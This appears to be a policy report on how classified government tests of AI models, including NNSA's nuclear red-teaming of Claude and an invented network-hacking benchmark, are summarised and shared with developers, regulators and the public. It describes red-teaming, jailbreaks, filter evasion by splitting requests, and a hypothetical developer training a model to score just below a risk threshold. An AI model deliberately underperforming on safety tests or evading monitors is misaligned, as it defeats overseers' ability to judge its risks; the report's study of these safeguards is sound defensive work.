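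Over-classification has been a problem for years, and was among the obstacles in an earlier inspector general's report covered in CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*. Poor training may be part of the reason. In 2014, the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* compared reviews of six intelligence organisations, including the NSA. Five of the reviews found that training did not adequately prepare staff to apply existing classification decisions, which the writer of a tear line has to do.

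None of these reviews covers tests of AI models. The NSA's benchmark for covered frontier models is only months old, so auditors have had little time to examine any summaries from it.

### An invented network test

In this invented example, an agency tests an unreleased AI model on a replica of a government department's computer network. The 20 tasks range from listing the machines on the network to taking over the server that controls everyone's accounts. The model completes 14. The agency rates 16 or more as high, 12 to 15 as borderline, and below 12 as low, so the model is borderline.

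The secret report lists the tasks the model completed and the weaknesses it exploited, and includes full transcripts. It also notes that the testers gave the model an ordinary employee's username and password at the start. The agency has moderate confidence in the rating because it ran each task only once.

Suppose the classification guide allows the agency to release some of this. The developer's version, which the agency shares as controlled unclassified information, might read:

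> Your model completed 14 of 20 tasks on a replica of a government network, which we rate as borderline. It started with an ordinary employee's login. In most of the tasks it completed, it found stored passwords and used them to reach other machines. In the other completed tasks, it used known flaws in outdated software. We ran each task once and have moderate confidence in the rating.

The engineers now know which skills to look at, and they can build their own test of whether the model searches for stored passwords. Without the transcripts, they cannot see how the model did the work or which of their safeguards should have stopped it. The agency has also left out the names of the outdated programs, because naming them would show an attacker where to start if the real department still runs them.

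The regulator's version could be shorter:

> The model scored in the borderline band, the middle of three, which covers 12 to 15 out of 20. The test measured how far the model could get through a government network with an ordinary employee's login, not whether it could break in from outside. The agency ran each task once and has moderate confidence in the rating.

This version gives the regulator a fair idea of what the test measured and how reliable it was. But the regulator cannot tell a model that was one task short of the high band from one that only just reached borderline. The version also omits how the model succeeded, so the regulator cannot judge whether the developer's fixes address the right problem.

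The public version might read:

> A government test found that an AI model with an ordinary employee's login could carry out many of the steps needed to take over an office network. The agency has moderate confidence in this finding. Organisations should install software updates promptly, avoid storing passwords in files, and limit what each account can reach.

A hospital's network manager could act on this the same day. The advice is standard, and the manager may have heard it many times before, but the test adds a reason to hurry. Someone choosing between AI products would learn nothing useful, because the model's name is missing.

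| Part of the secret report | Developer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 14 of 20 | Lost | Lost |
| Band | Borderline | Borderline | Lost |
| Limits of the band | Lost | 12 to 15 | Lost |
| Tasks completed | Main type only | Lost | "Many of the steps" |
| Weaknesses used | General types | Lost | Only as advice |
| Transcripts | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Starting access | Kept | Kept | Kept |
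| Confidence | Kept, with the reason | Kept, with the reason | Kept, without the reason |

The agency should write the three versions together, because their readers will talk to each other. The developer has the exact score, and the regulator has the limits of the band. If they share this information, the developer learns that the high band starts at 16, and could train its next model to score no higher than 15. An agency worried about this could remove the limits from the regulator's version, but the regulator would then have to take the word "borderline" on trust.

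### How a true summary can mislead

All three versions mention the employee's login. If a writer cut that detail, the sentence would read, "The model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks on a replica of a government network." That is accurate, but many readers would imagine the model breaking in from the internet, when it started inside the network. A regulator who made this mistake might press the developer to block requests for help with getting into networks, even though the test was about what the model could do after getting in.

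The omission also makes scores impossible to compare. A second model might complete only ten tasks but start without a login, so that it has to gain access on its own. That model may well be the more dangerous one, but a regulator who saw only the scores would rank it lower.

A careful writer could still cut the login by mistake, because it looks like part of the method, which a tear line is supposed to protect. Some details probably need protection, such as the account the testers used and the system it belonged to, but the words "an ordinary employee's login" don't reveal either.

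Leaving out the agency's confidence causes a different problem, because readers can't tell how easily the rating could change. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of completing each task, independently of the others. If the agency ran the whole test again, the model would score 16 or more about 24% of the time and below 12 about 11% of the time, so it would land in a different band in about one run in three. (The scores would vary less if the model found some tasks very easy and others nearly impossible.) A regulator who reads "We rate the model borderline with moderate confidence, after one run" can see that it may be worth asking for another test, which they couldn't learn from "The model is borderline."

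The best-known example of a public document dropping the uncertainty expressed in its classified counterpart is the CIA's October 2002 paper on Iraq's weapons. The intelligence agencies produced a secret National Intelligence Estimate on the same subject that month. A Senate committee later compared the two and found that the public paper left out important dissenting opinions and overstated what the agencies knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The secret version said "We assess that Baghdad has begun" renewed production of several chemical weapons, but the public version dropped "We assess that" and stated the claim as fact, according to an article archived by Global Policy Forum. The public version also left out an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile.

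The paper may not strictly have been a summary. The historian John Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points out that a draft existed in July 2002, before Congress insisted on the secret estimate, so some of the differences may have been there from the start. But the public could not see the secret estimate, so readers could not tell how unsure the agencies were.

Directive 208 now forbids this kind of change because it requires confidence levels to match. It is less clear whether the directive requires a summary to mention the login that the model started with in the invented test. The better reading is that it does, because the login is part of the context that Directive 208 says readers should get. But a writer could argue that "14 of 20 tasks" is consistent with the secret report even without the login. An agency could settle the matter in advance by listing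 the test conditions that every summary must include, along with the model version. Even then, the directives would not bind a civilian regulator who shortened the summary again for a minister.

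## How secret nuclear tests became a filter for Claude

In the best documented case of an NNSA finding reaching a developer, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon. It did not write a tear-line summary. Anthropic used the list to build a filter, a program that labels conversations as dangerous or harmless. By August 2025 it was running the filter on some of its users' conversations.

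### Tests in a Top Secret environment

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave staff time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in one before. A weapons specialist cannot type a secret question into an ordinary chatbot, because the question would end up on commercial servers.

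Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. It told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, contains more detail about what the company received. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.) Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear tests itself and had worked with NNSA under a formal partnership since February 2024, two months before the date Axios gave for the first tests. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gave the company "only high-level metrics and guidance".

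Anthropic did not explain what the metrics measured, or whether they included the scores by topic that its engineers would find most useful.

### From a list of warning signs to a filter

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA used what its staff had learned to write a "carefully curated set of nuclear risk indicators", as Anthropic called it. The indicators help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

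NNSA chose what went on the list and wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic did not name the level in its announcement. The list was most likely controlled unclassified information, because the company's policy and safeguards teams used it to build part of a commercial product. They could hardly have done that with a classified document, even if some of them held clearances.

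A list of warning signs can be much less sensitive than the knowledge behind it. A bank might tell its cashiers to watch for repeated cash deposits just under the reporting limit without telling them about any investigation. Similarly, NNSA can describe what a worrying conversation looks like without revealing how to build a weapon or which of Claude's answers were correct.

Anthropic and NNSA then developed the filter in stages:

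1. NNSA supplied the indicators and some example prompts.
2. Anthropic's staff built the filter from the indicators.
3. They used the examples to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts (invented requests of the kind a user might type), some worrying and some harmless.
4. They ran the prompts through the filter and sent the results to NNSA.
5. NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the expected labels.
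6. Anthropic adjusted the filter in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

It is hard to tell from the public account how much the red-teaming contributed. NNSA's specialists already knew which steps in building a weapon are difficult, and they might have written a similar list without testing Claude. But the tests may have shown them which of those steps a chatbot could help with, or how users might phrase their requests.

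### Why both sides needed synthetic prompts

NNSA could not give Anthropic its secret test questions, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. These limits stood in the way of the obvious check, which was to try the filter on those questions and on real conversations with Claude. Anthropic used synthetic prompts for privacy reasons, according to a company spokesperson quoted in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic described this gap between a security agency and a private company as the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work.

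Synthetic prompts solved the problem because they contained neither side's secrets. Anthropic could write them and run them on its own computers, and NNSA could look at the results without seeing what any real person had asked.

NNSA also disclosed relatively little by checking the labels, because its staff could agree that a question sounded worrying without giving the answer. Several hundred such judgments would still give a good idea of which questions NNSA considers worrying, which is a reason not to publish the prompts.

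The test could only cover subjects that NNSA was willing to hint at. If even naming a certain step in building a weapon would help an adversary, NNSA would have to leave that step out of both the indicators and the example prompts. The filter might then miss questions about it, and the test score would not reflect those misses. NNSA's staff would know about the gap but could not tell Anthropic.

### How well the filter works

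FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts. The other figures come from Anthropic, which called the results preliminary.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that the filter caught | 94.8% |
| Harmful prompts that it missed | 5.2% |
| Harmless prompts that it flagged by mistake | None |
| Correct labels overall | 96.2% |

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the filter had flagged, and later corrected the error. A false alarm might inconvenience a physics student, while a missed dangerous conversation could help someone who wants a bomb.

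The mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test can also be estimated from these percentages. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the filter missed must equal 3.8% of all prompts, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 315 prompts, about 230 were harmful and 85 harmless, and the filter missed 12.

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the filter wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations, it would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 85. At a much lower rate, most flagged conversations could still be harmless, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are. If users had a million such conversations and 100 were dangerous, a filter that caught about 95 of the dangerous ones and had a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 10,000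 harmless ones.

Once the filter was running on real conversations, it raised some false alarms. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged some people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic used a second tool to summarise groups of flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. The filter therefore seems more useful for choosing which conversations to review more closely than for deciding which users to punish.

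The evidence that the filter catches real threats is weaker. In Anthropic's main example, it flagged the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and did not know about the filter. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers were not writing prompts for the filter, but they were not trying to get past it either. A weapons designer who suspected a filter might split a request into innocent-looking pieces or present it as coursework.

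The 94.8% figure may also be too high. Anthropic adjusted the filter after NNSA commented on its results, and did not say in its announcement whether the final figures came from new prompts. A filter usually does better on prompts its developers have already used to improve it.

In August 2025, the filter was an "experimental addition" that monitored an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If it monitored a random fifth of conversations, it would catch only about 19% of the dangerous ones, even with the same detection rate as in the test. Anthropic also did not publish how many real conversations the filter had flagged or how many of those were dangerous.

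### What Anthropic publishes

The Claude Opus 4 system card contains far more about biological risks than nuclear ones. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic also published its thresholds for judging the result, which treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of five times or more as a significant additional risk.

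An outsider can object that the groups were small or that 2.8 is too generous, but can't raise similar objections to the nuclear tests because the card has no nuclear score or threshold and does not describe the tasks. Anthropic withheld some biological results too, but published enough for readers to follow most of its reasoning.

Anthropic's later documents cover nuclear weapons less. The table of contents in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card still grouped nuclear risks with chemical, biological and radiological ones. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has sections on only four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also limits its weapons tests to chemical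 and biological ones, and its table of contents lists no nuclear section.

NNSA may still have tested these models. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, a public document that California law requires, describes how it assesses and reduces nuclear and radiological threats. Perhaps the company considers other risks more urgent. But the September system card has no nuclear section, so readers have no obvious place to find out whether NNSA tested the model or whether the filter is still running.

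The public record of the filter project leaves each group with a different part of the evidence:

| Evidence | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions and Claude's answers | Full access | High-level metrics and guidance | Nothing |
| Risk indicators | Full list | Full list | A description of their purpose |
| Filter's results on synthetic prompts | Results | Prompts and results | Percentages |
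| Real conversations that the filter flagged | Withheld to protect users | Full access | A few examples |

Without releasing the test results, NNSA passed on enough for Anthropic to build a safeguard that works at least some of the time. But an outsider would need the missing evidence to judge how good the safeguard is. Neither the announcement nor its press coverage includes a test of the filter on secret material. NNSA could run one on its own secure system and give Anthropic only the percentage of dangerous conversations the filter missed. If that figure were much higher than 5.2%, Anthropic would know that the list had a gap, though not what was missing.

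### Doubts about the threat

A filter for weapons questions is less useful if chatbots do little to help people build nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) gives some reason to think their help is limited. The Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It concluded that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. It suggested that the best response may be to strengthen security at nuclear sites instead of concentrating on what AI models can do.

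This is a good argument about terrorists, who would need to steal the material. It is weaker for a government that can already produce its own, because design advice might save its scientists time. A filter could also flag someone interested in weapons long before they had any material, and it costs fairly little compared with the harm from even one nuclear explosion.

Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce dangerous nuclear information. The best evidence on how much Claude actually helps is in NNSA's secret results. If the models gave little useful help, publishing that finding in general terms would reassure people without obviously helping a weapons programme. But if NNSA then said nothing about a later model, people would suspect that model was more dangerous.

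A filter built from NNSA's list could also miss some of the threats that most worry the Frontier Model Forum's experts, such as the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. They thought AI might help attackers find weak points by combining public information, plan an attack, or deceive a facility's staff. Someone who asks Claude to write a convincing email to a power station's employees may never mention weapons physics, so Anthropic would need other safeguards to catch that, such as those it uses against hacking and fraud.

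### Whether other developers use the list

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the filter could in principle have spread quickly. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it.

Anthropic's offer was less clear. It wrote of making "these resources available", but also described the project as a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". A blueprint would explain how to turn a list into a filter, but another company would still need the list, and probably NNSA's help in checking the labels. Sharing the finished filter would be quicker, but would also give more people a chance to work out what NNSA considers dangerous.

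The Forum's January 2026 update did not report that anyone else had adopted the list or the filter. It mentioned keyword filters as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's project as an example. Adoption outside Anthropic remains unconfirmed, though NNSA could have privately given its indicators to any of the other companies that have testing agreements with CAISI.

Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops warned that outsiders would struggle to assess weapons risks without classified information, so the Forum chose to study the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials instead. It hopes to develop tests that need no sensitive or classified information. Its continuing *AI-Nuclear Workstream* also aims to develop shared accounts of the threats and ways to reduce them.

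Companies and regulators without clearances, including those outside the United States, could use such tests. But much of the information about nuclear site security is also secret. The Forum acknowledged that, without realistic details of threats and weaknesses, developers can find it hard to design good tests or decide how much risk is too much. NNSA's list would still be useful to them because it draws on knowledge they cannot get elsewhere.

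Even if every Forum member adopted the filter, it would not cover open-weight models, which users can run without a filter. Developers could instead try to remove dangerous information from the training data. The Forum considers this promising but says it is still unclear how well it works. Developers would also have to know what information to remove, and NNSA's indicators might help them identify it.

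The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that by early March 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and given them six months to phase it out. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear tests.

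Anthropic can keep running the filter without NNSA, because it already has the list. But it would need the agency's help to add new warning signs, check a revised filter against expert judgment, or find out whether a newer Claude model gives better answers to secret questions.

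## Cleared staff at AI companies and safety institutes

NNSA could give Anthropic its list of warning signs because the company's engineers did not need special access to read it. Other findings, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak, lose most of their usefulness when an agency simplifies them enough to share this way. In those cases, the agency can show the secret report to a cleared employee of the developer, who acts as a liaison.

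### Clearing the company

A liaison cannot read a secret finding until the government has cleared both the liaison and the company. Under 32 CFR 117, the federal rule for companies that handle classified information, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it, according to eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The company must also need the information for a legitimate government purpose. A developer that wants to know how its model did in a secret test therefore depends on an agency's willingness to share the result. A testing agreement like the ones CAISI signs would probably be enough for sponsorship, because the rule covers agreements as well as contracts.

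The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for countering insider threats need personal clearances. Other senior managers do not need them if the clearing agency agrees and the company formally excludes them from classified matters.

If a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the clearing agency may require a security agreement and at least one cleared American as an outside director, under another part of the rule in the eCFR. Developers that raise money abroad may have to negotiate these terms before any of their staff can read a classified finding.

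The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most company clearances, does not publish how long they take. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, the agency receives about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

A limited clearance might suit AI tests better. It covers a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, and only the sponsoring agency's information. The sponsor must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. The NSA could in principle sponsor a developer for access to only the results of one benchmark.

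### Clearing the employee

The employee fills in a long questionnaire about their life, investigators check it, and officials then decide whether to trust the person. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported the average times for company employees in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
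| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If a developer nominated someone for a Top Secret clearance on the day it handed over a model, an average case would finish about seven months after the government's 30-day access window closed, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

These times can't be compared with older official figures, many of which left out the slowest 10% of cases. The new figures may also be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in December 2025 that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on the same job board as Jones's.

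The wait may also get longer. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

Officials can grant temporary access, usually for no more than a year, while they finish the checks. But a temporary Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data, so it would not let a liaison read NNSA's nuclear findings.

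Hiring someone who already has a clearance is much quicker. The Performance Accountability Council reported that Defense Department officials took about two days to accept a person whom another part of the government had already vetted. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose a former official as their liaison. But a former official may understand the agency better than the model, and may not see which details of a report an engineer would want.

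Before reading any classified material, the liaison signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness. The standard agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the liaison in writing.

The liaison also needs a secure place to read classified reports. A company needs separate government approval, beyond its clearance, to store classified documents. The most sensitive intelligence requires a specially secured room where visitors cannot bring phones or laptops. A company without such a room can send its liaison to a government building, but the liaison cannot check the report against company records or try a jailbreak on the current model while there.

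### One-day read-ins

In urgent cases, officials can use a read-in, a briefing that gives someone access to a particular secret. Chief executives of technology and defence companies received one-day Top Secret clearances to attend such briefings, according to KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012). The briefings were part of a partnership the government launched in 2008.

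In spring 2010, officials told executives from companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard that an attacker could turn their computers into useless "bricks" by altering the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but had not realised that anyone could use it to destroy a machine. They then reconfigured their computers to fix it.

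The executives learned only how serious the flaw was. Their engineers already knew what to repair, so the executives could order the repair without giving the secret reason for it. A read-in could work just as well for an AI developer whose engineers had already found a jailbreak but given it a low priority. If the engineers had never heard of the jailbreak, an order to fix it would be of little use to them.

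The FBI also gives some company employees short-term access after a shorter background check, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. For an AI test, the head of the safeguards team would probably be a better choice for this access than the chief executive, because the safeguards head could ask the testers technical questions.

### What a liaison can tell colleagues

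Most of a company liaison's colleagues have no clearance. A liaison who has read a secret report may tell them only what the agency has released, and the company's security officer cannot authorise further disclosure. If the finding appears in a newspaper, the liaison still cannot confirm it, because a leak does not declassify information.

The liaison can still be useful. One who manages a budget can move money or staff towards a problem. The liaison can also read the engineers' plans and judge privately whether any of the plans would deal with the weakness. If none would, the liaison can tell the agency what the engineers are missing and ask for a version the engineers can read. Because the liaison received the original report, he or she can probably request a tear line under Directive 209.

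Someone who has read both versions can also tell when a released summary has misled people. If the agency's summary of the invented network test left out the employee's login, and the engineers began defending against attacks from the internet, the liaison would see the mistake at once. The liaison could not correct the engineers without permission, but could tell the agency which sentence to add.

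A cleared liaison could give away a classified jailbreak through hints, without ever describing it. Suppose the engineers have a list of eight suspected weaknesses and the classified report confirms one. If the liaison answers yes-or-no questions about the list, the engineers can identify the weakness with three questions, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

A liaison can also hint at a classified finding by refusing to answer. If the liaison comments freely on seven of the weaknesses but declines to discuss the eighth, the engineers will infer that the finding concerns the eighth. Cancelling everyone's other work after a trip to Washington also gives them a hint.

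A careful liaison could ask the engineers to test all eight weaknesses, which would take more work but would not single one out. Better still, the liaison could agree on the instructions with the agency before leaving the building. An instruction such as "Test whether the safeguards hold when a user spreads a request over several conversations" might be harmless enough to release, even if the transcripts are not. The agency would then have written a very short tear line, with help from someone who knows what the engineers can use.

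A company could also get security clearances for a few engineers and have them build the fix in a secure room, working from the full report. The company would still need permission to use the result in its product. A filter trained on classified examples might reveal some of them to anyone who tested it patiently.

### Evidence from banks, power companies and other industries

The US government has for years given security clearances to private-sector staff so that they can receive warnings about threats to essential services. By 2016 it had sponsored more than 2,000 people through its Private Sector Clearance Program, according to a meeting summary published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2016).

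More recent clearance numbers are small for a country with 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reported that the Department of Homeland Security authorised 256 clearances for its private partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, though seven of the 19 people were still undergoing background investigations. Commerce and the Defense Department, the parent departments of CAISI and the NSA, authorised none for sharing cyber threat information with companies. Their experience with cleared contractors may help with AI tests, but they had no recent programme of this kind to copy.

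The best evidence on whether clearances help comes from GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2010), which surveyed 56 industry representatives from banking, communications, defence, energy and information technology. The percentages cover people who said they expected or received each service to a great or moderate extent:

| Service | Expected | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Timely threat information they could act on | 98% | 27% |
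| Classified or sensitive information they could act on | 87% | 16% |
| A secure way to share information | 78% | 21% |
| Security clearances | 74% | 33% |

About twice as many respondents were satisfied with the clearances as with the secret information. Clearing more people would have helped, but the government also had to give them useful information. One industry official told GAO that access to classified information had no value because recipients could not share it, and asked for unclassified information instead.

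The survey is old, and GAO warned that its results might not apply to other companies. But GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) reported the same complaint. Of the 21 federal agencies and outside bodies GAO interviewed, 13 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem. Transportation officials said only companies with cleared staff could attend some secret briefings.

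Some programmes also attracted few participants. About 15 organisations used a service that checked their networks against lists of known threats, some of them classified. In the energy industry, 68 companies had joined a programme open to more than 3,000. GAO treated both as examples of limited voluntary participation, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy alone. Small companies often had no cybersecurity staff to spare.

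AI developers are in a better position than most of these companies. There are few of them, they have money and large technical staffs, and an agency that has tested a model knows which developer to contact. Transportation Security Administration officials, by contrast, struggled to learn the names of companies that secret reports described as targets. But a large technical staff makes the liaison's last step harder. A developer's liaison may need dozens of engineers to understand how a safeguard failed, while a bank's liaison may need to persuade only one network manager to install an update.

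### Safety institutes and foreign staff

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the Commerce Department arranges their clearances and the company rule does not apply to them. They can work on secret tests in their own approved rooms or at a partner agency. A cleared CAISI evaluator still has much the same problem as a company's liaison when talking to an uncleared colleague or a developer.

UK AISI's staff go through British vetting. Regular access to Secret material normally requires a Security Check, and regular access to Top Secret material requires the more intrusive Developed Vetting. The institute's job advertisements have generally asked for a basic check and preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearances for particular posts. Much of its research team may therefore be unable to read a secret American finding, even if the US government agrees to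 share it with the UK.

Foreign nationals at American companies face stricter limits. The rule in the eCFR allows a non-citizen limited access to classified information only in rare cases, when a government contract urgently needs the person's unusual expertise and no suitable American is readily available. That access never covers Top Secret information, Restricted Data or intelligence, so it excludes all of NNSA's nuclear findings and probably many of the NSA's. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary clearances.

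A vetted British official might read an American finding through an intelligence-sharing arrangement, while a British engineer at the company that built the model could not. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so the person who knows a safeguard best may be ineligible for a clearance. The company would then have to choose its liaison from its American staff, and the liaison could not discuss the classified details with that expert.

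Unclassified versions do not always solve this, because agencies can mark controlled unclassified information as closed to foreigners. Officials at an industry council told GAO that American infrastructure companies with a presence abroad could not always get restricted threat information relevant to them. In June 2026, the government applied a similar limit to two of Anthropic's AI models, through an export order that covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

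### Anthropic's staff inside the NSA

In 2026 a few Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA while the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was trying to end its dealings with the company. Earlier that year, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which allowed it to remove Claude from its systems and bar the company's products from defence work.

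Two sources told Axios that by April the NSA was nevertheless using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model (*Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities. British intelligence officials said they had access to it through UK AISI.

In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA to help it use Mythos (Small Wars Journal, *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops*, 2026). The newspaper's anonymous sources said the NSA was using the model for offensive hacking (Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Small Wars Journal treated the hacking claim as unconfirmed.

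Engineers in this position could learn a lot about how their model performs on secret tasks, probably more than a liaison who reads one report. But their reported job was to help the NSA use the model, not to carry test results back to Anthropic. They would need the agency's permission to tell their colleagues about a weakness they saw there. The NSA might hesitate to give permission if it was using that weakness, or the same hacking skill, in its own operations.

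The arrangement also depended on politics. Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). The courts then disagreed about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised.

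The label restricts the use of Anthropic's products and does not by itself cancel anyone's clearance. But a company keeps its clearance only while it needs access for a government purpose, and a company that has lost its defence work may struggle to show that need. The NSA worked around the dispute in the spring because it wanted Mythos, but a smaller developer with a less useful model could not count on the same treatment. If the government ended a developer's clearance, the developer would have to return or dispose of its classified documents, including any secret test reports on its own models.

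## Whether developers learn enough to fix their models

Engineers may learn of a classified finding through a tear line, a list of warning signs or a cleared colleague. To fix the problem properly, they need the inputs that made the model or its safeguards fail, the type of failure, how often it happens, and a way to test the fix.

Engineers who have the failing inputs can reproduce the problem and see which safeguard failed. In describing its work to protect a browser agent against hidden instructions, OpenAI called finding the attacks a "necessary prerequisite" for robust repairs. The type of failure also matters, because a filter that misses one dangerous request may miss hundreds of similar ones. An engineer who sees only that request may train the filter to catch it but not the others.

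Engineers also need the failure rate. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 50 attempts. Engineers who try it 20 times have about a two in three chance of never seeing it work, and they may conclude that the testers made a mistake. The rate also affects how much retesting they need. To be 95% confident that a repaired safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, they would have to run the attack about 300 times without success. Engineers who have the failing inputs can run these tests themselves. Otherwise, the company has to send the repaired model back to the testers and wait for the results.

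| What the developer receives | Repair it permits | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict, such as "the safeguards are inadequate" | Withdraw the model, limit who can use it, or tighten every safeguard at once | Finding the weakness, except by searching from scratch |
| A list of topics, perhaps with scores | Restrict whole topics, and concentrate the company's own red-teaming on them | Separating dangerous requests from harmless ones on the same topic |
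| Sample cases | Reproduce some failures, block them and close variations, and measure the improvement | Knowing whether the samples are typical, or what else the testers found |
| Full transcripts | Trace each failure to its cause and redesign the safeguard | Checking the new design against attacks that nobody has tried yet |

The nuclear risk indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic fall between a topic list and sample cases, because some example prompts came with them.

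A developer given less detail about a finding usually has to make a broader fix, which also blocks harmless requests. Suppose people send a model 20,000 requests a day about flaws in software, and 50 of those requests use a jailbreak. A developer that knows only the topic can stop the jailbreak by blocking all 20,000, but this also turns away the other 19,950, including those from people trying to protect their own networks.

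### Full sharing in 2025

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic without the secrecy that separates testers from developers in a classified test. The companies' engineers got transcripts and could also talk to the people who had found the weaknesses.

CAISI's team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

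CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, its team built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Had CAISI sent a short summary after its first analysis, OpenAI might reasonably have given the flaws a low priority. The working attack showed they were urgent and gave the engineers something to test their fix against.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Its experts looked for ways around the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its filters. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI set up special versions of its systems so that UK AISI could follow up on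 what it had found.

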